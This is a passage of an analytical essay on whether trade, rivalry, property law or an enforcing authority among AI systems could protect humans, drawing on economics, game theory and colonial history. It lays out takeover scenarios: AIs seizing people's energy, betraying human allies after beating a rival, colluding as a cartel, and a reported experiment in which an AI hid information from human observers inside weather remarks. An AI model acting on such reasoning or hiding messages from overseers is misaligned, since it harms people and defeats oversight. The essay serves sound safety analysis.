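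The more often the AI trades, the less patient it has to be. With ten trades a year, it must value next year at least 99.4% as much as this year. With 10,000 trades a year of the same size, 0.25% is enough. Trade is therefore a much better safeguard if the AI depends on people every day than if it only occasionally buys something from them.

Trade doesn't guarantee peace even when it is worth more than attacking, because a party that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If trade is worth 5,001 in total, each side must be 99.9% sure the other will be peaceful. If it is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this problem and suggest granting the rights early, while people could still dominate AI systems that lacked them. Giving up that advantage would be evidence that people meant to cooperate.

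They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither group in these studies could do all of the other's work better and more cheaply, as a superintelligence might.

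A bigger problem is that the model gives the winner of a war a single prize of 5,000, while trade goes on creating value. An AI that seized power stations and data centres could also keep using them. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates this with an AI that values cat videos and could make 500 with the energy a person uses to make one. If the person made 100 a day, the AI could make 50,000 with the same energy. It would try to take that energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of succeeding, provided it would lose no more than one video by failing. It would accept even worse odds if it could keep using the energy for longer.

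Salib and Goldstein's model gives the opposite result, that a longer future favours peace. Which result is right depends on whether people produce more for the AI than the AI could produce itself with the resources they use.

### Why comparative advantage isn't enough

Both arguments rely on *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Salib and Goldstein describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that is short of computing power might pay people to maintain its servers, even though it could do the job better by controlling robots.

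This shows that trade can be worthwhile, but not that people can live on what they earn. The lawyer wouldn't pay more than $100 for the return if she could finish it herself in six minutes, or more than $10 if she could do it in 36 seconds. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point about wages, and Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes that the principle doesn't determine how the two sides will divide the gains.

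People also use land and energy that an AI could use for something else. Suppose a worker saves an AI $200 a day by maintaining servers, is paid $100 a day, and uses land and energy that could make the AI $400 a day. If nobody can take the worker's property, the AI gains $100 a day by hiring the worker. If the AI can take the property, it can give up that $100 a day and make $400 instead. Comparative advantage explains why the AI would trade with people whose property is secure, but it doesn't make their property secure.

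Yudkowsky applies this to the European conquest of the Americas. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes his remark about Native Americans that "their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on." A reader's comment there objects that what matters is the AI's opportunity cost, meaning what it gives up by doing a job itself. That is a good reason for the AI to hire people, but it also gives up whatever it could have done with the sunlight it leaves them.

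Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit. If an AI is short of computer chips, people are useful because they can work without them. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for energy, and it would do better to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that more powerful systems might escape this shortage by developing fusion reactors. That could happen, but people's safety would still depend on which resource runs short.

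### What economists expect human work to be worth

Recent economic models mostly describe what would happen to workers in an economy that respects their property, but they still help here because they separate two conditions that Thompson's argument needs. Wages must be high enough for people to live on, and people's total output must be large enough that an AI would be noticeably worse off without it.

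Wages and labour's share of income can move in opposite directions. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a 10% increase in AI capital raises real wages but reduces labour's share by about 1%, for example from 60% to 59.4%. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI can replace workers. Labour's share falls when the elasticity is above 1, and wages also fall when it is above about 3. Between those values, workers earn more but matter less to the economy as a whole.

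In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) looks at the long run, when AI can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy, from *supplementary* work, such as crafts or hospitality. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, but not without more bottleneck work. He concludes that AI systems will eventually take part in all bottleneck work, while people may still do some supplementary work without AI.

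Restrepo explains why people wouldn't keep any of the bottleneck jobs to themselves, even though comparative advantage might seem to imply that they would. If AI did some essential tasks and people did all the others, the output of AI's tasks would grow with computing power while the output of people's tasks stayed the same, and the shortage would hold back the whole economy. So AI has to help with both kinds of task.

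People would still earn something, because hiring them frees computing power for other uses. Restrepo even expects average wages to be higher than before, though his model doesn't include scarce farmland, whose price could rise with AI's demand for it. But labour's share of income falls towards zero. Output becomes the sum of what computers and people produce, so losing every worker would reduce it only by labour's small share.

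On Restrepo's figures, that share could become very small. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains together perform thousands of times more operations per second than all of today's computers, which he puts at 10²¹. But his long-run estimate for computers is 10⁵⁴, and if they reached only 10³⁰, people would account for less than 1% of the total even at the higher figure for the brain.

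Fortune (2026) reports Restrepo's view that most human work won't be automated, because it isn't important enough to be worth the computing power. If he is right, people could keep their jobs, but those jobs would give them little protection, because a threat to stop working is effective only if the work matters to whoever receives the threat.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives more reason for hope about physical work. Moving around and handling objects is easy for people but can take enormous amounts of computing. If some essential physical tasks need enough computing, people could keep doing them for a long time, or permanently if computing power stops growing, and labour would keep a positive share of income. Even if that share was small, people with essential jobs could have a lot of influence, as a strike by a few power-station engineers would show. However, Salib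 and Goldstein don't expect the general division between physical and digital work to last very long.

The essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people can keep specialising and trading with AI because they are imperfect substitutes for it. It presents this as a plausible argument supported by history, not a mathematical proof. It also predicts that people will own the AI systems and spend the profits on each other's work. That could support wages for a long time, but the AI Thompson describes has no owner.

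Horses are a historical counterexample. The historian Lowenstein points out in *The Obsolescence of the Horse* that railways increased the demand for horses, because growing trade meant more goods to carry over short distances. The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States peaked at over 25 million around 1920. Cars, trucks and farm machinery then took over almost all their work. Although people were fond of horses, they did not keep growing feed for all of them, and by 1970 only about three million of these animals were left.

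Unlike horses, people own land, can bargain and can see the change coming. These advantages offer protection only while AI systems respect people's property. The horse example still shows that a century of rising demand is weak evidence that demand will last.

### When rivals bid for people, and when they don't

Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as a single player, so their model doesn't show what rivalry would add to trade. With rivals, people could sell to the highest bidder, which can give them a larger share of the value of their work but doesn't make the work more valuable. Suppose a day's server maintenance is worth $900 to one AI and $800 to another, and a worker needs $100 a day to live. If only the first AI is bidding, it can hire the worker for just over $100. If both bid, the wage should rise to at least $800. But if the work is worth only $60 to either of them, competition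 won't raise the wage to $100.

For competition to restrain AI systems, people also have to be able to change employers. Someone who works online can do so in minutes, but AI probably needs people least for that kind of work. Mines, farms and power stations can't be moved, and an AI that depended on the people who ran them would have a strong reason to stop those people from leaving, as East Germany did with its workers when it built the Berlin Wall.

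The rival then has to let people in and take less from them than the first AI did. Thompson suggests that it might do so because it has little use for zinc, is more benevolent, or is better at stealing. But a rival with little use for zinc also has little reason to admit people who produce it, and a more benevolent one is already partly aligned. If all the rivals agreed to take 70 tonnes, moving would leave people no better off than under a single ruler. In the game about competing firms, the AI agents tended to act as a cartel, which suggests that rivals may not compete to offer people better terms even if they could.

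Competition makes rivals bid for useful workers, but it could even harm people once their work was worth less than the resources they used. Farmers who kept their horses after the neighbours had bought tractors had higher costs and risked going out of business. Similarly, an AI that spent a tenth of its energy supporting people who produced less than that in return would grow more slowly than a rival that didn't.

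Salib and Goldstein suggest postponing this with a law that bars AI systems from getting better at the tasks people do best. They would also bar AI systems from spending their earnings on weapons or political influence, since the right to own property could otherwise help them become too strong to need trade. Both laws would require people to give up some of what AI could do for them. Each AI would also gain by secretly breaking the rules while its rivals obeyed them.

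## Whether an AI that defeats a rival would still protect people

People whose work is worth little to an AI system could still be useful allies in a close contest with a rival, so the system would have a reason to protect them from that rival. The other central objection to the Madisonian proposal is that the system would no longer have this reason once it had won.

### Before and after the victory

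Suppose two AI systems are fighting over a prize worth 100, and each has a 50% chance of winning it. If people help one of them, its chance rises to 60%, so their help is worth 10. Leaving people their land, energy and other resources means giving up 5, because the AI could have used those resources itself. While the contest lasts, the AI gains 5 overall by protecting people, even if it doesn't care about them at all.

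After an AI defeats its rival, it gains nothing from people's help, but it still gives up 5 units by leaving them their resources. Protecting people now leaves the AI worse off, even though its goals haven't changed and it may never have lied to anyone.

Protecting people could still be worthwhile for the AI if it values them for themselves. It wouldn't have to value them much, since anything above 5 is enough, which is a twentieth of what it has just won. Protecting them could also be worthwhile if the AI expects another contest. If *q* is the chance that a comparable rival appears, and people's help would again be worth 10, then keeping them as allies is worth 10*q*, which is more than 5 only if *q* is above one half.

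The threshold of one half is what the AI gives up by protecting people divided by the value of their help, and both could change. If the AI's resources grow a hundredfold, the prize is worth 10,000, while people's resources may still be worth only 5. If people's help still adds ten percentage points to the AI's chance of winning, that help is worth 1,000, and a 0.5% chance of a new rival is enough to justify protecting them. But people probably wouldn't add that much to a fight between systems a hundred times stronger. If they add only a tenth of a percentage point, their help is worth 10 and the threshold is again one half.

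As an AI's resources grow, protecting people takes a smaller share of them. An AI that cared about people even slightly might give up 5 of its 10,000 units of resources to protect them. This is probably the best hope for people after one AI defeats its rival, but it relies on the winner being at least partly aligned, and rivalry does nothing to align it.

### Why a promise doesn't solve this

The AI and its human allies would both gain if it could promise to leave people their resources after the fight. Without that promise, people can expect the same treatment whichever AI wins, so they have no reason to help. But the AI decides whether to keep its promise after it has won, when keeping it would lower its payoff by 5 and breaking it would carry no penalty.

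Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to a conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human ability. It uses a standard model in which two parties can either divide a pot of resources or fight for all of it. Fighting destroys part of the pot, so there is always some division that both prefer to war. Each side insists on at least what it expects to get by fighting.

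The same model shows what happens to people when their ally's rival disappears. While the rival survives, it might join people in a fight against their ally, which gives them a fair chance of winning. The figures here are only illustrative:

| | People's chance of winning a fight | Share of the pot a fight destroys | Share for people that both sides prefer to fighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the rival's defeat | 40% | 20% | 32–52% |
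| After it | 1% | 20% | 0.8–20.8% |
| After it, if fighting people costs the AI little | 1% | 1% | 1–2% |

A promise of 40% is believable in the first row. In the second, the AI can demand a new deal, and people will accept almost anything. The bottom row is probably closest to what a superintelligence would face. Goldstein notes that the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, until strategic models no longer apply, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills.

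Goldstein is mainly concerned with AI systems that grow stronger through more computing power, sudden new abilities or self-improvement. A party in relative decline knows that its opponent will be able to take back any concession later, so it may prefer to fight now. People allied with an AI are also in relative decline, and helping the AI speeds up that decline. Bargains over territory can fail for a similar reason. Goldstein suggests that no deal over the Golan Heights was possible in the 1967 war because whoever held the high ground would gain a decisive advantage. If people help one AI destroy the only other AI that could stop it, they also give it a decisive advantage, with only its promise not to use that advantage against them.

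Saklakov proves a related result for one AI and one human authority. If each understands the other's incentives, peace is stable only when the AI would lose by turning on people. In the worked example, the AI would lose 5 by turning on them before it defeats its rival and gain 5 by doing so afterwards. People who foresee this have a reason to shut their ally down before it wins, and the ally has a reason to act before they do. So the alliance could end before the rival is defeated. Saklakov also suggests, without a formal proof, that one misaligned AI might attack people first to get ahead of another.

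People could ask for a guarantee, such as an off-switch that would still work after the victory. If the AI would lose more than 5 when they used it, it would have a reason to keep its promise. But Goldstein points out that a deal over an off-switch is a deal over power, and such compromises tend to be unusually difficult. The AI would have to accept the switch and then remain unable to disable it, even with everything it had captured from its rival. If people could arrange that, they would already control the AI and have little need to rely on its gratitude.

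People could also help an AI in instalments. Goldstein cites work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often manage a gradual shift in power by bargaining, while sudden shifts are more dangerous. If people deliver their help in ten parts worth 1 each, an AI that betrays them after the second part loses the other eight. But once the remaining help is worth less than 5, the AI does better by taking everything immediately. People would therefore have to stop helping well before the contest was decided, which suggests that they shouldn't want any AI to win it.

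### Keeping the contest going

People might support whichever AI is weaker so that neither wins, because both systems have a reason to treat people well as long as the stalemate lasts.

A lasting stalemate between the AI systems is the version of the proposal closest to Madison's, since he never intended one branch of government to defeat the others. It still requires people's support to matter, and the AI systems would keep improving during the stalemate while people mostly wouldn't. If people's help is worth 10 units at first and loses a tenth of its value each year, then after seven years it is worth less than the 5 units of resources needed to protect them. The systems could also make peace, even if they had never colluded before, and people would then lose their value as allies just as they would if one system won.

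If one AI wins, defenders of mutual checking can argue that new rivals may keep appearing. Someone may build another system, or a copy of the winner may develop different goals. An AI that has just survived a close contest might well think the chance of another is above one half.

But a victor can reduce the chance of a new rival, for example by taking over the factories that make advanced chips. It also has a reason to disempower people, because they are the most likely to build a new rival. If free people would build one with a probability of 60%, an AI that leaves them alone has a 40% chance of keeping its prize unchallenged and a 60% chance of having to fight for it again. Even with people's help, it wins that fight only 60% of the time. Its prize is then worth 40 + 36 = 76 on average, or 71 after subtracting what it uses to protect people. If it can rule out new rivals by disempowering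 people, it keeps the full 100. The fear of a new rival, which was supposed to protect people, therefore gives the AI its best reason to attack them. That fear protects people only if the rival would come from somewhere else, such as another AI that the victor has failed to find.

### What other AI systems would learn from a betrayal

An AI that defeats its main rival may still face other AIs, which might refuse to deal with it if it robs its human allies. Suppose its trade with these AIs is worth 40 and robbing people would gain it 5. It should then leave people alone if robbing them would raise the chance of losing that trade by more than 12.5 percentage points.

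Assadi's January 2026 blog post, *The case for AI property rights*, relies on a fear of this kind. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, take it all and easily win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would then fear for their own property. If AI systems owned property under the same laws as people, they would have a similar reason to leave people's property alone.

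In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, with Assadi as the guest, the AI researcher Daniel Filan (2026) doubts that the comparison works. Other Americans can easily imagine themselves in an Alaskan's place, but AI systems that do all the useful work might draw a line between those who produce and those who don't. Assadi answers that every AI will eventually fall behind newer ones while still owning what it has earned, so a rule that lets others take the property of the unproductive would threaten any system that expects to become obsolete.

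Filan then imagines a group of top AI systems that never become obsolete and do 60% of the work, while weaker systems do the other 40%. The weaker systems might strike or demand higher wages if they saw people robbed. But the top systems could get rid of them and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. The conquerors of Alaska had no similar option. Assadi replies that the weaker systems could wreck their computers first, and that the economy may always need small, cheap models for simple jobs, so someone would have to build them again.

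Assadi's answer is good if the line runs between the useful and the useless, because any AI could become obsolete and end up on the wrong side. It's much weaker if the line runs between AI systems and people, because an AI can't become human. It could watch another AI rob people and correctly conclude that its own property was safe.

One of Assadi's own examples supports this. President Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with the Cherokees and other Native nations and forced them to move to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was costly for the United States, because other Native nations then took its offers less seriously and its wars with them got worse. That is plausible, but it was other Native nations that lost trust in the United States, while Britain and France went on trading with it. An AI that betrayed its human allies might likewise keep the trust of every other AI, even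 if every other human stopped trusting it.

### Rules that leave people out

The most ambitious reply applies even if people aren't useful as workers or allies. In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) compares living among vastly more capable robots to retiring abroad. A retiree would want the country's inhabitants to respect property and leave them in peace, and wouldn't worry much about whether the inhabitants shared their values. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on their investments if robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with people.

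Assadi develops this idea by treating secure property as a *focal point*, a line so obvious that many parties can expect each other to respect it without agreeing on anything else. Abandoning it can be disastrous. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned grain and banned private trade. Assadi says in the interview with Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy can't explain the whole decline. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because the Bolsheviks threatened almost everyone's property, while AI systems could seize only humans' property and keep respecting each other's.

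Critics concentrate on the possibility that AI systems would respect each other's property but not people's. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines two AI systems agreeing on which of them owns what. They needn't also agree that most of the Earth belongs to people. If one of them then took people's property, the other wouldn't regard it as a thief, any more than we think a farmer is a thief for taking a hen's eggs. *On Owning Galaxies*, an online essay, similarly argues that misaligned AI systems might recognise each other's property, but that people wouldn't be parties to the agreement.

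The hen comparison is imperfect because hens have never legally owned their eggs, whereas people would start out owning nearly everything, with contracts and court records to prove it. AI systems that wanted to exclude people would have to take away an existing protection. In response, the supplement describes an imaginary city whose laws give most of the property to mice and oblige humans to carry out the mice's decisions. Nobody would expect that arrangement to last, even without knowing how it would end. This comparison is also imperfect, because mice, unlike people, can't read a contract or notice that someone has broken it.

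American slavery is a more serious precedent, because it involved no difference in ability. For decades the United States had reliable property law for white people while the same law treated enslaved Black people as property. White owners didn't conclude that they would be enslaved next. A secure system of property can therefore exclude millions of people who live and work within it, as long as it is clear who is excluded and those it protects are confident that they will stay protected.

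Assadi accepts that the reply fails if AI systems settle on property rights for AI systems alone, or if they coordinate so well that they no longer need property rules. It also fails if one AI quickly outgrows everyone else, because no one whose alarm mattered would be left. Assadi thinks an AI-only property system is unlikely because AI will probably enter the economy gradually and unevenly. Amazon is far better at organising things than a beach ice cream seller, but it doesn't take over the stand, because both belong to one legal system. If people and many different AI systems came to own shares in the same companies, removing the human shareholders would mean rewriting many contracts and deciding which AI got the shares.

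The longer AI systems operate under common rules before they can do without people, the more it will probably cost them to replace those rules. But they would pay that cost only once. If replacing the rules costs eight times what people's property would bring in each year, the change pays for itself in eight years, and an AI may be willing to wait much longer.

Goldstein gives another reason to doubt that common rules would hold. Focal points that limit wars usually need some symmetry between the sides. Each side in a human war has a reason to spare the other's civilians because it has civilians of its own, but AI systems may have no civilians or cities. Respect for property is a more promising limit because AI systems would own things too, but it would restrain them only if someone could take those things away in return.

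Even rules that include people may not be enough to protect them. *On Owning Galaxies* points out that a much more capable AI could probably get people to sign away what they own in a legally binding way. Hanson's retirees can live safely among honest strangers, but they would be less safe if every salesman in the country were far cleverer than they are.

### Native nations between France and Britain

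Colonial North America allows a rough test of this, because Native nations bargained with two rival empires and then one of the empires lost.

Dickason (1986), in *Amerindians Between French and English in Nova Scotia, 1713–1763*, describes how the Mi'kmaq used the rivalry between France and Britain to bargain with both. In 1713, France gave up mainland Nova Scotia to Britain but kept Cape Breton Island, so the Mi'kmaq lived between the two. They expected annual gifts, which in their diplomacy marked an active alliance. In 1716, the French governor brought a third less than usual to the yearly meeting. The Mi'kmaq refused everything and said they would get what they needed from the English. Two years later, a chief told the British lieutenant-governor that if the English wanted friendship, they would have to give presents every year, as the French king did.

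It worked, at least on the French, who reorganised their gifts in 1720–21 and matched English prices in trade. The British saw presents as a kind of bribe and were slower to give them. They held a feast and gave presents in 1722, a month before a war with the Abenaki and their allies, and gave more while negotiating peace from 1725. According to Dickason, both empires cared less about the Mi'kmaq as allies than about the trouble they could cause as enemies. French letters from the fortress of Louisbourg between 1713 and 1760 mention well over 100 ships captured by Native fighters.

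Native nations around the Great Lakes also played the empires off against each other, as the Newberry Library's *Native Nations in an Age of Empire and Revolution, 1750-1783* recounts. Algonquian-speaking nations treated the French governor as a "father" who owed them gifts, protection and help settling disputes. The historian Richard White called this mutual accommodation the "middle ground".

After France's defeat in the Seven Years' War, Native nations could no longer play the French and British empires against each other. Native nations had fought on both sides, but none were present when the empires negotiated the peace of 1763 in Paris. Jeffery Amherst, who commanded the British army in North America, stopped most of the traditional gifts to Native nations and favoured intimidation instead. British settlers moved into the Ohio Valley. Britain's allies suffered too. The Haudenosaunee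 Confederacy had sided with Britain, but as early as 1762 Kinderuntie, a warrior from the Seneca, one of its nations, complained that the British had driven out the French and then stayed on Native land.

So far this fits the objection. Britain paid for goodwill while France was competing for it, and stopped paying once France was gone.

But Britain soon had to give some of it back. In 1763, Pontiac, an Ottawa chief, and a coalition of several nations seized British forts across the Ohio Valley, and George III forbade most settlement west of the Appalachian Mountains, partly to calm the frontier. After the war, Britain also lifted restrictions on trade, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *The British Era*. France had not returned and no new rival had appeared, but the Native nations had shown that they could inflict serious losses on Britain by themselves, even if Britain won.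 In the bargaining model, such a war destroys a fifth of the pot instead of almost nothing. People facing a superintelligence might be unable to do that much damage.

The concessions were also fragile. Britain enforced the settlement line only loosely, and smallpox and a series of defeats weakened the nations that had fought for it. After American independence, those nations could no longer play one empire off against another. Even helping the winning side brought little protection. The Lenape signed a treaty with the Americans in 1778, and three years later hundreds of American soldiers sacked two of their villages.

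The Mi'kmaq did somewhat better. They still live on their ancestral lands, but kept only a tiny fraction of them. Dickason argues that their insistence on their sovereignty led the British to explicitly acknowledge Native land rights in treaties and helped prepare the way for the royal proclamations of 1761–63. However, the 1763 proclamation, which became the basis for later land treaties, didn't cover the eastern settlements where the Mi'kmaq lived, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Aboriginal European Relations*.

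Formal rules had also failed to protect Native people earlier. English colonists adopted the principle of paying for Native land in the seventeenth century, and the principle lasted, but Dickason describes many of the purchases as fraudulent and some as hard to tell from theft.

### Princes who kept their lands

India under British rule had a different outcome. Assadi mentions in one sentence that some royal houses older than British rule kept their lands until 1948, and the wider history supports this. Britain defeated France in India as well. It had beaten the Marathas by 1818, and in 1849, after two hard wars, it annexed the Sikh Empire in the Punjab, the last major Indian power outside its control. It also took over many smaller states in those decades. Yet hundreds of princes kept their thrones, and Britain largely stopped annexing their territory after the rebellion of 1857.

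Britain had practical reasons to protect the princes. They governed about two fifths of the subcontinent at little cost to Britain, and many had stayed loyal during the rebellion. In terms of the worked example, protecting them took few resources, and their help remained valuable because Britain feared another uprising, even though it had no comparable rival left in India. Protection mainly benefited the princes, who had something to offer, rather than their subjects. It also ended when Britain left, and within about two years of independence the new Indian government had absorbed almost all of the princely states.

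A victorious AI might keep some people in a similar position if it feared unrest and governing through them took fewer resources than doing the work itself. That could be true for a while if the AI was short of robots or computing power, but it is unlikely to stay true if the AI can run as many copies of itself as it needs.

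## Whether rivalry works only under a stronger authority

An AI that had beaten its rivals could break its promises to people because nobody could make it keep them. The human contests that Brin takes as models, such as markets, elections, science and courts, mostly avoid this problem. Winners and losers usually keep obeying the rules afterward, so it matters why they do.

### A lawsuit, step by step

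Suppose a chip supplier claims that a cloud company owes it $5 million, and the company refuses to pay. Rivalry helps in the lawsuit that follows, because each side looks for documents and witnesses that hurt the other, and the judge learns far more than either would have volunteered. But at every step someone could gain by cheating or walking away, and what stops them comes from outside the contest.

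| Step | How someone could escape the rules | What prevents it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier sues | The company ignores the summons | The court can rule against it in its absence |
| Each side demands documents | The company hides the damaging ones | Fines, or jail for contempt of court |
| Witnesses testify | A witness lies | Prosecution for perjury |
| The company loses and appeals | It moves its money abroad in the meantime | It usually has to post a bond to delay payment |
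| The company loses the appeal | It refuses to pay | Officers seize its property, or its bank has to hand over the money |
| The officers arrive | Armed guards turn them away | The police and, in the end, the army |

The other rows in the table depend on the bottom two. A ruling made in the company's absence would be worthless if nobody could later take the company's money.

Most lawsuits never get that far, but force still affects how they end. If the supplier has a 60% chance of winning and a trial costs each side $500,000, the supplier expects to gain $2.5 million from a trial and the company expects to lose $3.5 million. Both do better by settling for an amount in between. But if the company is so powerful that courts can collect only one judgment in ten, the supplier's expected winnings fall to $300,000, less than its trial costs. Its threat to sue is no longer believable, so the company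 doesn't need to offer a settlement.

Science relies on force the least. A physicist who loses an argument usually keeps their job, so there is little to fight over, though the law still forbids breaking into a rival's laboratory. Elections are closer to the AI case because the parties compete for power. A defeated party accepts the result partly because it might win next time, and partly because the police and the army will obey the winner. An AI system would have neither reason to accept defeat if it expected the defeat to be permanent and had its own means of fighting.

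### Hobbes and the referees

Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) gives the classic argument that agreements need an enforcer. Suppose two people with no government over them agree to an exchange, and one has to deliver first. The other can then keep the goods and give nothing back. The first person can foresee this, so they don't deliver. Promises don't help, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Hobbes concluded that people need a common power strong enough to make breaking an agreement worse for them than keeping it.

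Hobbes also explained why people would accept such a power. He thought people were roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by surprise or by joining with others. He concluded that nobody is safe without a government. This reasoning fits AI badly. People living among much stronger AI systems would have every reason to want an enforcer, but an AI with nothing to fear from people wouldn't want one for their sake. It might still want protection from other AI systems, but rules that ignored people could provide that.

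Brin accepts that competition needs rules and referees, whether developers build the rules into the AI systems or governments impose them on the owners. In a blog post, he argues that politics is how people compete to find the policies that keep other competitions fair. That seems right, but the losers in politics have to obey the rules too. In the comments on the post, a reader's exchange with the chatbot Pi raised the further problem of who would oversee the body that sets the rules.

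### Order without a ruler

Hobbes was too pessimistic about people. Thompson notes that cooperation has survived without a state in a wide variety of settings, citing the economists Avner Greif and Peter Leeson and the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, among others.

Greif studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Egypt might have to trust an agent in Sicily with a whole cargo. According to Greif, the merchants wrote to each other about how agents behaved, and they all refused to hire an agent who had cheated any one of them. Suppose an agent can steal goods worth 50, and the future business of each of 20 merchants is worth 5 to him. If only his victim stops hiring him, he loses 5 and the theft pays. If all 20 do, he loses 100 and it doesn't. (The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie dispute this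 account and argue that the traders relied on courts as well.)

Ellickson studied how ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, dealt with straying cattle. They mostly ignored the law, and many of them misunderstood it. Neighbours kept a rough mental account of who owed whom a favour. If someone wouldn't control his cattle, neighbours gossiped about him first and, if that failed, might harm the animals. Ellickson argued that this works in close-knit groups, where news travels easily and members have roughly similar power over each other.

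Leeson's best-known example is the pirates of the early eighteenth century, who couldn't take their disputes to court. Crews wrote down rules, elected their captains, and elected a separate quartermaster to control food and punishments. They had this separation of powers decades before Madison, and it worked because the crew were armed, outnumbered the captain, and could remove him if he abused them.

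All these cases depended to some extent on repeated dealings, shared information and rough equality. People would have trouble meeting those conditions among stronger AI systems.

| Condition | Why it mattered | Whether people would meet it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated dealing | Cheating costs the cheat future benefits | Only while AI systems want something people provide |
| Shared information | Others find out and can punish the cheat | Partly, since news of a known betrayal would spread quickly but people might miss a hidden one |
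| Rough equality | Victims and their friends can hit back | Probably not, unless other AI systems take their side |

AI systems may hide their motives better than humans do, which could weaken one way of enforcing agreements. The Foresight Institute calls the refusal to hire people who break contracts a powerful "cultural technology", but points out that it depends on humans being bad at hiding their motives, since shame and nervousness show. The institute describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad inside information about Microsoft. It wasn't supposed to disclose this information, but it was allowed to discuss the weather. When asked whether to invest in Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. The remark meant nothing to human observers, but a second AI worked out the hidden information from it and changed its investment advice.

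Even when order without a ruler succeeds, it benefits the group that maintains it. Ellickson also studied whalers, who settled ownership disputes without courts when two crews had harpooned the same whale. Their rules prevented a lot of fighting between ships but did nothing to stop the whalers from killing too many whales. The pirates' constitutions did not protect the merchant ships they robbed. AI systems could likewise keep good order among themselves without including people in it.

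### The balance of power among states

States are the closest example of armed rivals with no government above them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a new balance is already forming between them around AI. If one country tried to gain sole dominance with a powerful AI, others could sabotage the project with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres, so each country would hold back from trying. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

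This balance depends on states being able to see what their rivals are building and to damage it in time. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the balance to maintain itself. They want governments to put data centres far from cities, let others see what happens inside them and say clearly how they would escalate. They also recognise the temptation to strike before a rival gets too strong. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

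Under their proposal, governments would threaten each other's AI projects, so people would still control the means of enforcement. If AI systems balanced each other directly, people would be more like a small state among great powers. Small states have sometimes done well in that position, but between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up all of Poland, partly to preserve the balance of power among themselves.

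So a balance of power can prevent one AI from dominating and still leave anyone weaker unprotected. It also has a poor record of keeping the peace. The European great powers went more than forty years without fighting each other before 1914, and then the alliances meant to balance them pulled most of them into the same war.

### A coalition of AI systems

If people can't rely on order arising by itself, someone has to enforce the rules. AI systems could do this together, each agreeing to join the others against any system that breaks the rules.

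The coalition wouldn't need every system. Suppose there are five equally strong systems, and it takes at least two to overpower one. If each of the other four has an independent 70% chance of joining in against a violator, enough will join 92% of the time. If the chance is only 30%, enough will join just 35% of the time. Fighting uses up resources and every system would rather leave it to the others, so the lower figure may be more realistic.

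The League of Nations had this trouble in 1935, when Italy invaded Ethiopia, another member. The League condemned the invasion and imposed sanctions, but left out oil, which Italy's army needed most. Britain and France didn't want to push Italy towards Germany. Italy had conquered Ethiopia by the following May. Together, the other members were much stronger than Italy, and they had promised to act, but Ethiopia wasn't important enough to the strongest of them.

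People could easily be in Ethiopia's position. A coalition of AI systems would have a strong reason to stop one member from attacking another, since any of them could be next. It would have less reason to stop a member from robbing people, unless the other members cared about people or needed them.

### One AI as the police

Some writers on AI safety suggest giving the job to a single AI, which would act only against systems that were gathering too much power. This role would be less demanding than running the world, because the AI would need to know only how much power is too much, not what makes a human life go well.

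But the police AI would have to be stronger than anything it might need to stop, and an AI that can stop every other AI can also stop people. Its designers could train it to be reluctant to use power by penalising any intervention larger than necessary. If the penalty were too high, the AI would not act to stop a takeover, and if it were too low, the AI could take over itself. Nobody would find out how well the penalty had been set until the first real emergency. The plan also depends on whoever builds the strongest AI choosing to make it a police officer rather than use it for themselves.

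In 1689, John Locke made the essential objection to absolute rulers like the one Hobbes wanted. He wrote that it makes no sense to protect yourself from polecats and foxes by putting yourself in the power of a lion.

A variation is to have many AI police officers, just as a city has many human ones, and to weaken all AI systems, for example by limiting their lifespans or making it hard for them to copy themselves. Human police officers are safer than Locke's lion because each is mortal, replaceable and not much stronger than anyone else. But developers would have to accept these limits on their own systems. A developer that secretly ignored them would gain an advantage, so this arrangement also needs an enforcer.

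### The dilemma

An enforcing authority therefore can't make the AI systems it supervises obey if it is weaker than they are. If it is a stronger AI, people depend on that one system, and the outcome is unipolar after all. A stronger human authority can make the AI systems obey, but then people already control them, and rivalry only supplements that control.

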